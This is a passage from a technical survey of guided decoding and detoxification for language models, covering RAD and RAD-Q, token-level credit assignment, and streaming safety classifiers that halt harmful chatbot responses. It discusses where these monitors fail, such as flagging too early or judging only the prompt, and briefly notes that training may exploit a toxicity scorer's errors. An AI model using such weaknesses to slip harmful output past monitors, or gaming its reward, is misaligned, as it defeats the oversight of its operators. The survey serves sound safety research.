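| No guidance | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.5 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 50 | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.1 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 50 | 0.183 | 1.1% | 17.6 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 2.1% | 32.4 |
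| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Toxicity falls steadily as β rises, and perplexity hardly changes up to β = 100. The text also remains varied, with the ratio of distinct word pairs to length at 0.81 for every β from 10 to 100. RAD does about as well as Quark without changing the base model's weights, although the Quark figures come from an earlier paper and an earlier version of Perspective API.

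The large gap in perplexity between RAD and DExperts is harder to interpret. Going from 20 candidates to 50 raises RAD's perplexity from 13.1 to 17.6 at the same toxicity, so some of its fluency comes from ignoring less likely tokens. When Troshin and colleagues later limited DExperts to the top 20 tokens too, it still gave a worse trade-off between toxicity and perplexity on 1,000 prompts than RAD-Q, their faster version of RAD.

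RAD was weaker on the LLaMA models, where it adds the least computation relative to the base model. At β = 100 it reduced the average worst toxicity of LLaMA 65B from 0.337 to 0.232, and 8.1% of prompts still had a toxic continuation, compared with 0.5% for GPT-2 Large. Toxicity dropped to 0.133 only at β = 500, and by then perplexity had risen from 10.4 to 28.6.

Deng and Raffel suspect that tokenization is the cause. The reward model, GPT-2 Small, splits text into the same tokens as GPT-2 Large, but LLaMA splits it differently, so with LLaMA the reward model receives token sequences unlike those it was trained on. They recommend using a small reward model from the same family as the base model.

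Troshin and colleagues did this for LLaMA-2, with a reward model based on TinyLLaMA. At β = 100, the average worst toxicity was 0.123 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because TinyLLaMA is also about nine times the size of GPT-2 Small. Twenty passes through TinyLLaMA, which has 1.1 billion parameters, take about three times as much computation as one pass through the 7-billion-parameter base model, so guided writing would take roughly four times as much as unguided. The 1.03 figure applies only to a very large base model with a very small reward model, and in that experiment the two models' tokens didn't match.

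RAD remains a common baseline. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) reran it on newer models, including Llama 3.1-8B, in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*.

### Filling in a table from a few cells

The averaging argument works for short, common prefixes. Most longer prefixes occur only once even in two million comments, so each has only one label to average. During generation, the network will mostly score prefixes that no commenter wrote, and those scores depend on how it generalises.

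Troshin and colleagues study this by treating the rewards as a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each vocabulary token. Each cell contains the reward for the row's prefix followed by the column's token. The comment "you people are idiots" fills four cells with the comment's score: "you" after the empty prefix, "people" after "you", and so on. A typical row has one known cell and tens of thousands of empty ones. Training a reward model then amounts to matrix completion, the same problem as predicting a customer's ratings for films they haven't seen.

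How hard a table is to complete depends on its rank. A table has rank 1 if every row is a multiple of a single row, rank 2 if two rows are needed to build all the others as weighted sums, and so on. Troshin and colleagues define the minimal rank of a table with gaps as the lowest rank of any complete table that agrees with the known cells.

Their simplest example has one known cell in each row:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
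|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix 1 | ? | ? | 0 | ? |
| Prefix 2 | ? | 0.5 | ? | ? |
| Prefix 3 | 1 | ? | ? | ? |
| Prefix 4 | ? | ? | ? | 1 |

Rank 1 is enough to complete the table here. One way is to copy each known number across its row, which makes every row a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1). Another is to copy each known number down its column, which makes every row equal to (1, 0.5, 0, 1).

Both completions fit the labels perfectly, but they lead to very different guidance. Copying the numbers across gives all candidates after a prefix the same reward, so the base model writes as it would without guidance. If the numbers are copied down instead, each token has a fixed reward regardless of what came before it, and guidance works like a list of good and bad words.

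One might expect that a table with many gaps can always be completed at a low rank. Troshin and colleagues disprove this with a rule about names. The rows are texts that end in a first name, the columns are last names, and some combinations are allowed (1) while others are blocked (0):

| | Last name 1 | Last name 2 | Last name 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name 1 | 1 | ? | ? |
| First name 2 | 0 | 1 | ? |
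| First name 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every cell below the diagonal is 0 whatever goes in the gaps, so the determinant is the product of the numbers on the diagonal, which is 1. A table with a nonzero determinant has full rank, so three names require three independent rows. Likewise, 1,000 names would require 1,000 independent rows, even though nearly half the cells in that table would be empty.

Rewards can depend on context without requiring a high rank. "Pig" is an insult after "you are a" and harmless after "we roasted a". But if every prefix were about either people or food, and the rewards were the same throughout each group, the table would have only two different rows and a rank of at most 2. The rank becomes high when many contexts each have their own exceptions, as the first names do.

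### One call per candidate or one call in all

Rank matters because it limits a much faster design. Troshin and colleagues call the original method RAD-V and their own version RAD-Q. The names come from reinforcement learning, where the value function V rates a situation and the value function Q rates an action in a situation.

RAD-V feeds every candidate token through the reward model, so it needs k calls per step. RAD-Q feeds in only the existing prefix s, once, and reads off a score for every token in the vocabulary:

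score(s, v) = h(s) · w + h(s) · W e(v).

Here h(s) is the reward model's hidden state after the prefix, a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, and e(v) is the fixed vector that represents token v. Training adjusts the vector w, the matrix W and the network that computes h(s). The first term is a baseline score for the prefix, and the second is how much token v raises or lowers it.

Both terms use h(s) only as a set of multipliers, so each row of the table is a weighted sum of the same 768 rows. The table's rank therefore can't exceed 768, however well the network computes h(s). RAD-V doesn't have this limit because it processes the candidate token together with the prefix through all the network's layers.

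Troshin and colleagues confirmed the difference on a table of 1,024 artificial names built like the one above. RAD-V fitted it with a mean squared error below 0.000005, while RAD-Q's error stayed above 0.0001. For scale, predicting 0 in every known cell would give an error of about 0.002.

They also point out that the limit qualifies a theorem behind GenARM, a related method that scores all tokens in one call. Under that theorem, the two designs are equivalent if the network can represent any function.

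The toxicity data, however, do not seem to need a high rank. Troshin and colleagues completed the Civil Comments table numerically, leaving out prefixes with only one known cell because these add at most 1 to the rank. The error at rank 255 was 0.000034, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.006 per label. At rank 767, the typical error per label was 0.0007. They also used a trained RAD-V to compute full rows of its table for randomly chosen prefixes. The rank of the resulting table tended to stay below 768, although RAD-V can represent tables of higher rank.

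These measurements show that RAD-Q can represent the known labels, but not whether the true prefix values, including those in the empty cells, also have a low rank. Troshin and colleagues say that some patterns of toxicity may need a higher rank. Possible examples are slurs that are offensive only in combination with particular groups or names. Such patterns may be too rare in the comments to affect the average error.

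### Letting the model abstain

RAD-Q scores every possible next token, including tokens that never followed a similar prefix in training. Each prefix in a training comment comes with only one next token. The loss has no target for the tens of thousands of other tokens, so their scores could be much too high or too low. At a guidance strength of 50 or 100, a few tokens with mistakenly high rewards would be enough to spoil a sentence.

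Troshin and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss. At each position in a training text they draw one token v′ at random from the whole vocabulary and add

penalty = ( h(s) · W e(v′) )².

This pulls the second term of the score towards zero for random tokens, so their score approaches the baseline for the prefix. The labels counteract this only for tokens that made a difference in the comments. If there is no such evidence for any candidate token, all candidates get the same score, and the base model's probabilities are unchanged after rescaling.

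In the small table with one known cell per row, the penalty favours copying numbers across the rows over copying them down the columns. This is a cautious choice, because both fit the labels, and copying across leaves the base model's behaviour unchanged. With an overwhelming penalty, though, every row would be constant, and the method would produce fluent text without reducing its toxicity.

The penalty has a modest effect in practice. Without it, RAD-Q lowered toxicity by a similar amount but generated text with slightly higher perplexity. Removing the separate baseline term as well made the results slightly worse still. The penalty also lowered the rank of the table that RAD-Q produced, as expected.

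### How the faster version compares

Troshin and colleagues trained two versions of RAD-Q. They trained the first on the comment labels, with the same weighted squared loss as RAD. They distilled the second from Deng and Raffel's trained reward model, using that model's score for each prefix and next token in the comments as the target instead of the comment's label. Both training methods include the penalty for random tokens.

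They repeated the RealToxicityPrompts test with GPT-2 Large and 20 candidates per step, and rescored RAD-V with the version of Perspective API current in mid-2024. Each table cell gives the average worst toxicity, then the perplexity.

| β | RAD-V | RAD-Q, distilled | RAD-Q, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.184 / 12.1 | 0.212 / 12.0 | 0.185 / 12.3 |
| 100 | 0.149 / 12.6 | 0.160 / 12.7 | 0.143 / 14.8 |
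| 200 | 0.115 / 15.0 | 0.117 / 15.8 | 0.113 / 25.3 |
| 300 | 0.099 / 19.1 | 0.097 / 24.5 | 0.102 / 45.8 |

Under mild guidance, distilled RAD-Q steers less than RAD-V at the same β, so it is fairer to compare them at settings that reach the same toxicity. Their perplexities are then close over most of the range. Near a toxicity of 0.115, distilled RAD-Q has a perplexity of 15.8 and RAD-V has 15.0. At the strongest setting, RAD-V's perplexity is clearly lower, at 19.1 compared with 24.5 for distilled RAD-Q.

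The order reverses on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of guided texts resembles the base model's unguided texts, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. At β = 300, the distilled version scores 0.75 and RAD-V scores 0.69. The evidence on fluency under very strong guidance is therefore mixed.

At β = 50, RAD-Q trained on labels alone performs about as well as RAD-V and the distilled version. With stronger guidance, its perplexity rises to 25.3 at β = 200 and 45.8 at β = 300, but its toxicity is no lower than that of the other two. The toxicity gap is wider when measured with an open-source classifier than with Perspective. At β = 300, the average worst toxicity under that classifier is 0.050 for labels-only RAD-Q, 0.027 for RAD-V and 0.022 for the distilled version.

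The two versions of RAD-Q have the same architecture, so the rank limit can't explain why one does worse. Troshin and colleagues suggest that the training targets explain the difference. A short prefix such as "you" appears in comments with thousands of conflicting labels, and a network trained on those labels has to learn their average. RAD-V has already learned this average, so its scores give the student a single consistent target. Distillation needs no additional annotation, but it does require training RAD-V first.

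They also tried replacing the squared loss with cross-entropy, which is common for predicting probabilities, but the trade-off between toxicity and fluency became slightly worse. Both losses reach their minimum at the same weighted average of the labels, so they differ only in how well training approaches that average.

On LLaMA-2, with TinyLLaMA as the reward model, distilled RAD-Q again had about the same trade-off between toxicity and fluency as RAD-V. At β = 100 and 7 billion parameters, RAD-V reached a toxicity of 0.123 with a perplexity of 27.7, and distilled RAD-Q reached 0.142 with 25.3. The saving in computation also matters most here, because RAD-Q needs one pass through TinyLLaMA per token instead of 20. This reduces the estimated computation for guided generation from about four times that of unguided generation to about 1.2 times.

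## Finding the toxic words when only the whole text is labelled: MIL-Decoding

RAD predicts how toxic a comment with a given opening tends to be, but it does not identify which words made a particular comment toxic. If a network could find those words from the labels alone, a sampler could suppress them and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

Researchers call this problem credit assignment. The learner receives a single reward at the end and has to work out which of many earlier steps led to it. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, avoid the problem by giving GPT-3.5 a task description, a few examples and the generated text, and having it mark the spans responsible for the text's score. The tokens in those spans receive a reward in addition to the Perspective score for the whole text. GPT-2 Large became less toxic after fewer training samples when retrained with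 both rewards than with the Perspective score alone. The span rewards alone also worked better than the Perspective score alone. But this approach needs a model that can already recognise toxic words.

### A text as a bag of tokens

Multiple instance learning treats each training example as a bag of instances and assumes that only the bag has a label. For toxicity, the text is the bag and its tokens are the instances, and the aim is to find the toxic words from the label on the whole text. Thomas Dietterich and colleagues introduced the idea in 1997 to predict drug activity, where a molecule can take many shapes and works if at least one fits the target.

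Under the strictest version of this assumption, a text is toxic if at least one of its tokens is. A clean label is very informative because it means that no token is toxic, whereas a toxic label doesn't identify which tokens are. The network scores each token, combines the scores into one for the text, and compares the result with the label. Because nobody labels the tokens, their scores are useful only if the rule for combining them makes them useful.

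Taking the highest token score follows the strict assumption, but each text then trains only one token's score. If "people" starts with the highest score in "you people are idiots", the toxic label raises the score of "people" and does not train the score of "idiots". Taking the plain average trains every token, but a single insult then has little effect on the score of a long text. One word with a score of 0.95 and 19 others with scores of 0.05 have an average of only 0.095. A common compromise is a weighted average, with weights that the network also learns.

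*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) detects harmful responses from models that read both images and text. Its network averages the tokens' hidden states using learned weights, then classifies the result. A penalty on the entropy of the weights, −Σ a log a, favours putting most of the weight on a few tokens. For four tokens, equal weights have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94. The weights measure how much each token matters to the classification. A token can matter a great deal in a harmless text, so guiding a sampler also requires a toxicity score for each token.

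### From token scores to next-token probabilities

Xu Zhang and Xiaojun Wan (2023) built such a network for *MIL-Decoding*. They trained it on texts with one toxicity label each, to predict the toxicity of the whole text and of each token in context. During generation, the network computes a toxicity distribution over the possible next tokens. MIL-Decoding combines this with the language model's probabilities, so that tokens that would be toxic after the current prefix become less likely. In automatic tests and human ratings, the method reduced toxicity more than the methods Zhang and Wan compared it with, but it also slightly reduced fluency.

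A hand calculation shows how token scores can emerge from text labels. Take a network that combines its scores by a weighted average, partway through training:

| Token | Toxicity score | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| you | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| people | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| are | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| idiots | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.665 |

The products add up to 0.685. The text is labelled toxic, so the loss is −log 0.685 ≈ 0.38. The derivative of this loss with respect to a token's score is minus the token's weight divided by 0.685, which is −1.02 for "idiots" and −0.15 for each of the other words. Training on this label therefore raises all four scores, but the gradient for "idiots" is seven times as large as for each of the others.

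Clean texts push word scores down. Suppose "you people are wonderful" has the same weights, and "wonderful" has a score of 0.05. The total is then 0.055, and the clean label pushes the score of each of the first three words down with a force of about 0.11. Two clean texts with this opening therefore outweigh one toxic text, and the scores of "you", "people" and "are" fall. "Idiots" rarely appears in clean texts, so its score stays high.

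The network learns which words are toxic by comparing texts, and this fails when the data contain no suitable contrast. If "people" appeared only in toxic texts, nothing would push its score down, and the network could fit every label while treating "people" as an insult.

If the scores are good, they could guide generation through the same exponential factor as in RAD. In the earlier example of choosing between "idiots" and "wrong" after "you people are", a score of 0.95 for "idiots" and 0.05 for "wrong", with a guidance strength of 2, would make "wrong" about four times as likely as "idiots".

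### When no single word is toxic

Some texts are toxic even though none of their words is toxic on its own. "You belong in a zoo" is an insult, but "you belong in a film" and "tigers belong in a zoo" are harmless.

Adding up fixed word scores cannot reproduce these four labels. Suppose the insult should total 1 and each of the other sentences 0. Then "you belong in a zoo" and "tigers belong in a film" should together total 1, while "you belong in a film" and "tigers belong in a zoo" should together total 0. But both pairs contain the same words, so their totals must be equal. Taking the highest word score also fails, because every word in the insult also appears in a clean sentence and so must have a low score.

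A network that scores tokens in context can give "zoo" a high score after "you belong in a" and a low one after "tigers belong in a". This assigns the toxicity to the word that completes the insult, which a sampler can still avoid. In "a zoo is where you belong", that word is "belong". Assigning all the toxicity to it is a convention, since "zoo" is just as necessary to the insult. A network that reads the sentence in both directions could instead assign it all to the first word, but that would not help during generation, when the later words do not exist yet.

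### A token's toxicity is not its prefix value

Even perfect token scores would not give exact guidance. Neither "you" nor "they" is toxic in the running example, so a sampler that penalises only toxic tokens leaves each at 50% probability. If the next token determines whether the reply is toxic, about 28% of replies stay toxic, compared with 12% under exact guidance. ARGS gives the same 28% when the whole reward falls on the last token.

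Not penalizing "you" spares clean replies that begin with it. The approach works well when a harmless alternative is available just before the insult, but poorly when the prefix has already made a toxic ending likely.

### Scoring each sentence by the change it causes

A classifier for whole texts can also assign credit without any new training, if a program applies it repeatedly as the text grows. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, do this with Perspective API at the end of each sentence. With T for the toxicity score,

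reward for sentence j = T(first j − 1 sentences) − T(first j sentences).

Suppose the score is 0 for an empty text, then 0.05, 0.60 and 0.45 after each of three sentences. The rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.15. The second sentence contains the insult and gets the large penalty. The third gets a small reward, perhaps only because it is bland and dilutes the insult, so a drop in the score doesn't always mean that a sentence did any good.

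The rewards add up to −0.45, because every score except the first and last is added once and subtracted once. Wu and colleagues compare this with a reward for the whole text of 1 minus its final score, here 0.55. The two totals differ by the same amount for every text, so if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the sentence rewards favour the same texts as the whole-text reward. They also arrive sooner and closer to the words that caused them.

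Wu and colleagues used both rewards to retrain GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts, with continuations of up to 48 tokens. They sampled four continuations per prompt, took the worst score for each prompt, and averaged these scores over all prompts. Each result is the average of three runs.

| Method | Worst toxicity per prompt, average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
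| Whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

These toxicity figures are not comparable with RAD's, which take the worst of 25 continuations. Within the table, sentence rewards cut toxicity by more than half and hardly affect perplexity. Wu and colleagues also plot toxicity on the development prompts, which fell much faster per training step with sentence rewards than with the whole-text reward, but they don't say how many steps this saved. They suggest that sentence rewards help by locating the toxic content. Both rewards favour the same texts, so the gap more plausibly comes from easier learning than from a better goal.

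This requires one call to Perspective per sentence instead of one per text. Perspective also scored the results, so part of the improvement may come from exploiting its errors, although that applies to both rewards.

### From sentences to tokens: REPO

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether working with single tokens makes changes more precise. Its method, REPO, retrains the language model rather than guiding its decoding, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of the same prompt.

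REPO trains a small classifier to predict from each token's hidden state whether the token came from toxic or non-toxic text. Every token takes the label of its text, so even harmless words in toxic texts are labelled toxic. The language model trains against this classifier, changing its hidden states until the classifier can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. A second loss keeps the language model's predictions on non-toxic text close to the original model's. On GPT-2 Small, REPO lowered average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.51 to 0.19, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 28.0 to 28.2.

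In an ablation, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues averaged the hidden states over short segments before passing them to the classifier. They measured how far retraining had moved the hidden state of each token in a toxic text. The large changes were concentrated on the toxic words when the classifier used single tokens, but spread over neighbouring words when it used averaged segments. Averaging also worsened the trade-off between toxicity and general performance.

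Averaging probably explains much of this. When the classifier sees only the average of a segment, it gets the same training signal for every hidden state in that segment. When it sees single tokens, words that look the same in toxic and non-toxic texts do little to help it tell the texts apart, so it learns mainly from the words that differ. This is again credit assignment by comparison, and it works even though most of the token labels are wrong. The evidence for localisation is thin, however, because the comparison is a pair of heat maps for a single prompt. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also describe the worse trade-off without giving numbers alongside it.

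### Classifiers that stop a response midway

Companies that run chatbots want to stop a harmful response before the user has read it, but most safety classifiers were trained on complete responses. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested such classifiers on unfinished text. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 92.8 on complete responses by F1, a 0-to-100 measure that reflects both false alarms and missed cases. On growing prefixes its score fell to 78.6, and it wrongly stopped 37% of the harmless responses. Reward models trained on complete texts face the same problem when ARGS applies them to prefixes.

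Li and colleagues therefore created FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for every word. They first tried two automatic ways of finding harmful words. One compared the probabilities that an uncensored and a safety-trained version of the same model gave to each word, and the other asked a strong language model directly. Neither gave reasonable labels. They instead had a language model label whole sentences, then used a simple rule to mark content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. The labels are a rough guide at best, because the rule marks "recipe" and "water" in a harmful recipe as well as the dangerous ingredient.

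Their classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from these word labels and from the label of the whole response. A further loss ties the two together, using the assumption from multiple instance learning that a harmful response has at least one harmful token:

loss = −log( 1 − R + R · M ),

where R is the predicted probability that the response is harmful and M is the highest probability for any of its tokens. If R is 0.9 and M is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. Raising M to 0.95 lowers it to 0.05. The loss hardly reacts to the opposite mistake, a harmful token in a harmless response, which the word labels have to correct. Without this loss, F1 dropped from 97.9 to 92.5 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 97.5 to 96.1 for the largest one.

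The monitor stops a response once it has flagged a set number of tokens. On average, it stopped harmful responses 18% of the way through, and it caught more than 80% of them within the first 30% of their tokens. The test labels came from the same process as the training labels, so these figures partly measure how well the monitor reproduces that process.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team labelled tokens for Qwen3Guard-Stream using only labels on whole responses, with none for words or sentences. The team searched each harmful response for the token where the harm began. Several language models continued the response from every prefix, and a classifier for complete responses judged the results. A prefix passed this test if at least 85% of its continuations were unsafe or controversial. A large language model then judged whether the prefix was already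 harmful, regardless of how it might continue. The first token to pass both tests was taken as the start of the harm. That token and all later ones received the response's label, and all earlier ones were labelled safe.

The continuations in this procedure provide estimates of prefix values, but the second test largely discards them. In the running example, "you" leads to a toxic reply 90% of the time, so it passes the first test. It fails the second because "you" alone is harmless, and the classifier therefore learns to label it safe. That label suits a program that should interrupt only harmful text, but the 90% estimate would be more useful to a sampler.

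On 813 responses in which people had marked the first harmful sentence, Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first alarm within that sentence 86% of the time. But Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of these responses, so a program that always raised an alarm at the first word would score higher. On complete benchmarks, Qwen3Guard-Stream scores only about two points of F1 below the version that reads whole responses.

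*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests timing more strictly. People marked the first harmful token in 300 responses, and both Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to flag the response well before that token. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overreaction to keywords. Some early flags could also be correct predictions that the response would become harmful, but this test counts them as premature.

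Their own method again uses whole-text labels. It breaks each hidden state of an existing classifier for complete responses into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It then takes each feature's highest value across the tokens of a response and selects the 32 features that best separate safe from unsafe responses. Each new token's risk score is a weighted sum of these features. The method's average F1 on three sets of responses was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best competing streaming classifier. Nearly all of this lead comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, and the method did worse on BeaverTails, at 81.2 against 84.6.

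Annotators also struggle to agree on the exact token where harm begins, so the Qwen team had them mark sentences. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences throughout. Its classifier checks each finished sentence while the chatbot writes the next, and the user sees only checked text. It caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. Guided decoding can't wait for the end of a sentence because it has to choose between candidates for every token.

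A classifier can even assign credit to the prompt instead of the response. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found that 98% of the unsafe responses in their first training set were harmful from the first token. A classifier could do well on such data by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. When their classifier was given a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, it judged both correctly for only 13.9% of the pairs. They added 106,043 responses designed around its errors, including many that turn harmful partway through, and averaged the weights of the old and new classifiers. F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6. More labels of the original kind would probably not have fixed the problem, because a classifier could predict them so well from the prompt alone.

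Kavumba and colleagues train their classifier, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the finished response is likely to be, rather than to find where harm begins. For each prefix, they sample 16 continuations, score the completed responses and use the average score as the target. After "you" in the running example, the target would be about 0.9. On the 813 marked responses, StreamGuard raised an alarm by the end of the marked sentence in 92.6% of cases, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and missed 4.9%, compared with 7.9%. It raised no more false alarms than Qwen3Guard-Stream on a separate set of harmless responses that sound risky.

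This target is close to a prefix value, but for a mixture of two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models rather than a single base model.

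## Predicting the final score from a prefix: Controlled Decoding, Re-Control and SASA

Guided decoding needs a value for each prefix, which can be estimated by averaging the scores of the base model's completions. A developer with a scorer for finished texts, such as a toxicity classifier or a sequence-level reward model, can therefore label prefixes without hiring annotators. The base model completes a prefix, the scorer rates the result, and a second network learns to predict that rating from the prefix alone. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, by Sidharth Mudgal and colleagues, compares two ways of training this network.

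### Training on sampled completions

The simpler loss goes back to FUDGE, a 2021 method by Kevin Yang and Dan Klein. The base model writes a response y to a prompt x, and the scorer gives it a reward r(x, y). That reward becomes the target for every prefix of the response:

loss = ½ · Σ ( V(s_t) − r(x, y) )²,

where s_t is the prefix after t tokens, V is the network's prediction, and the sum runs over all t. Apart from the weights, this is RAD's loss. But RAD trains on comments by people, and here the base model writes the training texts.

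The reward of a single completion is a poor estimate of the prefix value, which is the average reward over completions. Predicting the prefix value still minimizes the expected loss because, as with RAD, the best prediction for a prefix is the average of its targets. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, training on these single rewards converges to the same solution as training on the true prefix values.

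A 100-token response supplies 100 training targets this way. StreamGuard, which samples 16 continuations for each prefix, would need 1,600 continuations to label the same prefixes. But targets from a single response are noisier. In the running example, where a clean reply gets a reward of 1, the target after "you" is 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, so it typically differs from the true value of 0.1 by about 0.3. An average over 16 continuations would typically be off by about 0.075.

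### Training on the next prediction

The second loss relies on the Bellman equation, a basic identity of reinforcement learning. The value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities. In the running example, the value before the first word is 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.5. Mudgal and colleagues turn the identity into a training target:

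loss = ½ · Σ ( V(s_t) − target_t )²,

target_t = Σ p(v | s_t) · V(s_t, v) if the text continues, summed over every token v in the vocabulary,

target_t = r(x, y) if the text has ended.

The network also computes the target, but training treats it as a fixed number and adjusts only the prediction on the left. Controlled Decoding calls this version CD-Q and the one trained on sampled completions CD-FUDGE.

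CD-Q can train on texts the base model didn't write, because it averages over next tokens using the base model's probabilities, whoever wrote the prefix. In principle, this solves RAD's problem with commenters who are more polite than the base model. But the target includes predictions for tens of thousands of next tokens that never followed the prefix in the training data, and errors in those predictions spread to earlier prefixes. The actual reward also enters only at the end of a text, so it takes many updates to affect predictions at the beginning.

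During generation, both versions multiply each token's base probability by exp(λV), where λ is the guidance strength. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this is optimal for a narrower goal than exact guidance. They optimize one guided token at a time and assume that the unguided base model will write everything after it, so their prefix value is a plain average of rewards.

### Harmlessness improved mainly with longer blocks

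Mudgal and colleagues tested both versions on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model that they also used to initialize the scoring network. The rewards came from a sequence-level reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs. They used a larger PaLM 2 model to compare the guided responses with unguided ones.

Guiding the base model token by token brought little improvement, but using the same predictions to choose between blocks of tokens worked much better. The base model generates K alternative blocks of, for example, 32 tokens, the program keeps the block with the highest predicted value, and the process repeats from there. Both CD-Q and CD-FUDGE gave substantial gains this way, though neither matched best-of-K, which generates K complete responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate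 and divergence from the base model.

Tokenwise guidance did better when the reward was the length of the response, which a program can measure without error. Both tokenwise versions then gave a better trade-off than DPO and IPO, two methods that retrain the base model. Noise in the harmlessness predictions may therefore partly explain why tokenwise guidance was weaker on harmlessness. Two candidate tokens usually differ little in value, so a small error can reverse their order, whereas two blocks of 32 tokens can differ a great deal.

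A further test supports this. Mudgal and colleagues used the trained networks to choose the preferred response in 1,500 pairs from the Anthropic test set. The original reward model was right 71% of the time and both prefix scorers 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The responses were complete, so the scorers had no future text to predict, yet they still lost more than a third of the reward model's advantage over chance. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this to noisy training data. Training the scorers on Reddit conversations instead of the Anthropic dialogues may also have contributed.

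### What the free labels cost

Producing the labels takes computation but no annotation. CD-FUDGE must generate and score a fresh set of responses, and CD-Q must run the base model over every training text to get its next-token probabilities. For toxicity, another difficulty is that most completions of an ordinary prompt are harmless. If 1% are toxic, 10,000 completions contain only about 100 toxic ones.

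The predictions also repeat the scorer's mistakes, such as giving a high toxicity score to any mention of gay people. Generating more completions makes the network reproduce these mistakes more closely.

Finally, a prefix's value depends on the base model that continues it, so in theory a new base model needs a new network. In practice, the loss from reusing an old one can be small. Mudgal and colleagues used the CD-Q network they had trained for PaLM 2-XXS, unchanged, to guide the larger PaLM 2-XS, and it did about as well as best-of-K on helpfulness and harmlessness. This transfer was possible because the network's input is text, which any language model can supply. However, the two models come from the same family and probably continue most prefixes in similar ways.

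### Re-Control: moving the hidden state uphill

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, instead predict the final reward from the base model's hidden state. Their method, Re-Control, borrows from control theory, which uses small corrections to keep a changing system on course. Re-Control treats the base model's state as the system and corrects it by adding small vectors as the model generates text.

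The network that predicts the reward has only two or three layers. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), a later method that copies its design, lists three layers for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which comes to about 34 million weights. That is roughly a quarter of RAD's reward model. With o_t for the hidden state at step t, the loss is

loss = Σ ( V(o_t) − target_t )²,

where target_t is V(o_{t+1}), the network's prediction one token later, or the final reward if the text ends there. This is again a Bellman-style update. Unlike CD-Q, which averages over every possible next token, it uses only the token that actually came next, so the target is cheaper to compute and noisier.

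At each step of generation, Re-Control computes the gradient of V, the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the predicted reward fastest. It then moves the state a short way in that direction and repeats this n times:

o ← o + α · ∇V(o).

The base model computes its next-token probabilities from the edited state. Kong and colleagues limit how far the state moves by keeping the step size α and the number of steps n small, rather than by adding an explicit penalty.

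In a small example, a hidden state has two coordinates, both 0. The output layer uses the first as the score for "you" and the second as the score for "they", so each word has a probability of 0.5. If the gradient is (−0.4, 0.4) and α is 1, one step moves the state to (−0.4, 0.4) and lowers the probability of "you" to 0.31. A second step with the same gradient lowers it to 0.17.

Kong and colleagues suggest that editing hidden states is more flexible than adjusting token probabilities, but the two are closely related at the final layer, where they train the value network. Adding a vector u to the final hidden state multiplies the probability of each token v by exp(w_v · u), before rescaling, where w_v is that token's vector in the output layer. The edit is therefore a form of guided decoding, with w_v · u as the reward. Its main advantage is speed, because one gradient adjusts the probabilities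 of all tokens without scoring each candidate separately.

Those implied token rewards differ from prefix values because the network evaluates the state before the next token is chosen, not the prefix with a particular candidate added. The rewards favor tokens that the base model tends to predict from states with good outcomes. This should often work, but a word can be common in such states without causing the good outcome.

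### What Re-Control achieved

Kong and colleagues tested Re-Control on the helpful-and-harmless dialogues, with Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B among the base models. GPT-4 compared Re-Control's responses to 300 prompts with those crowd workers had preferred. Re-Control had the highest win rate of the methods that leave the weights unchanged. Another of these methods, static editing, fits a linear predictor of the reward and adds the same vector at every step. Re-Control beat it by 11.7% on Vicuna-7B and 9.7% on Falcon-7B, so recomputing the direction as the text grows seems worthwhile.

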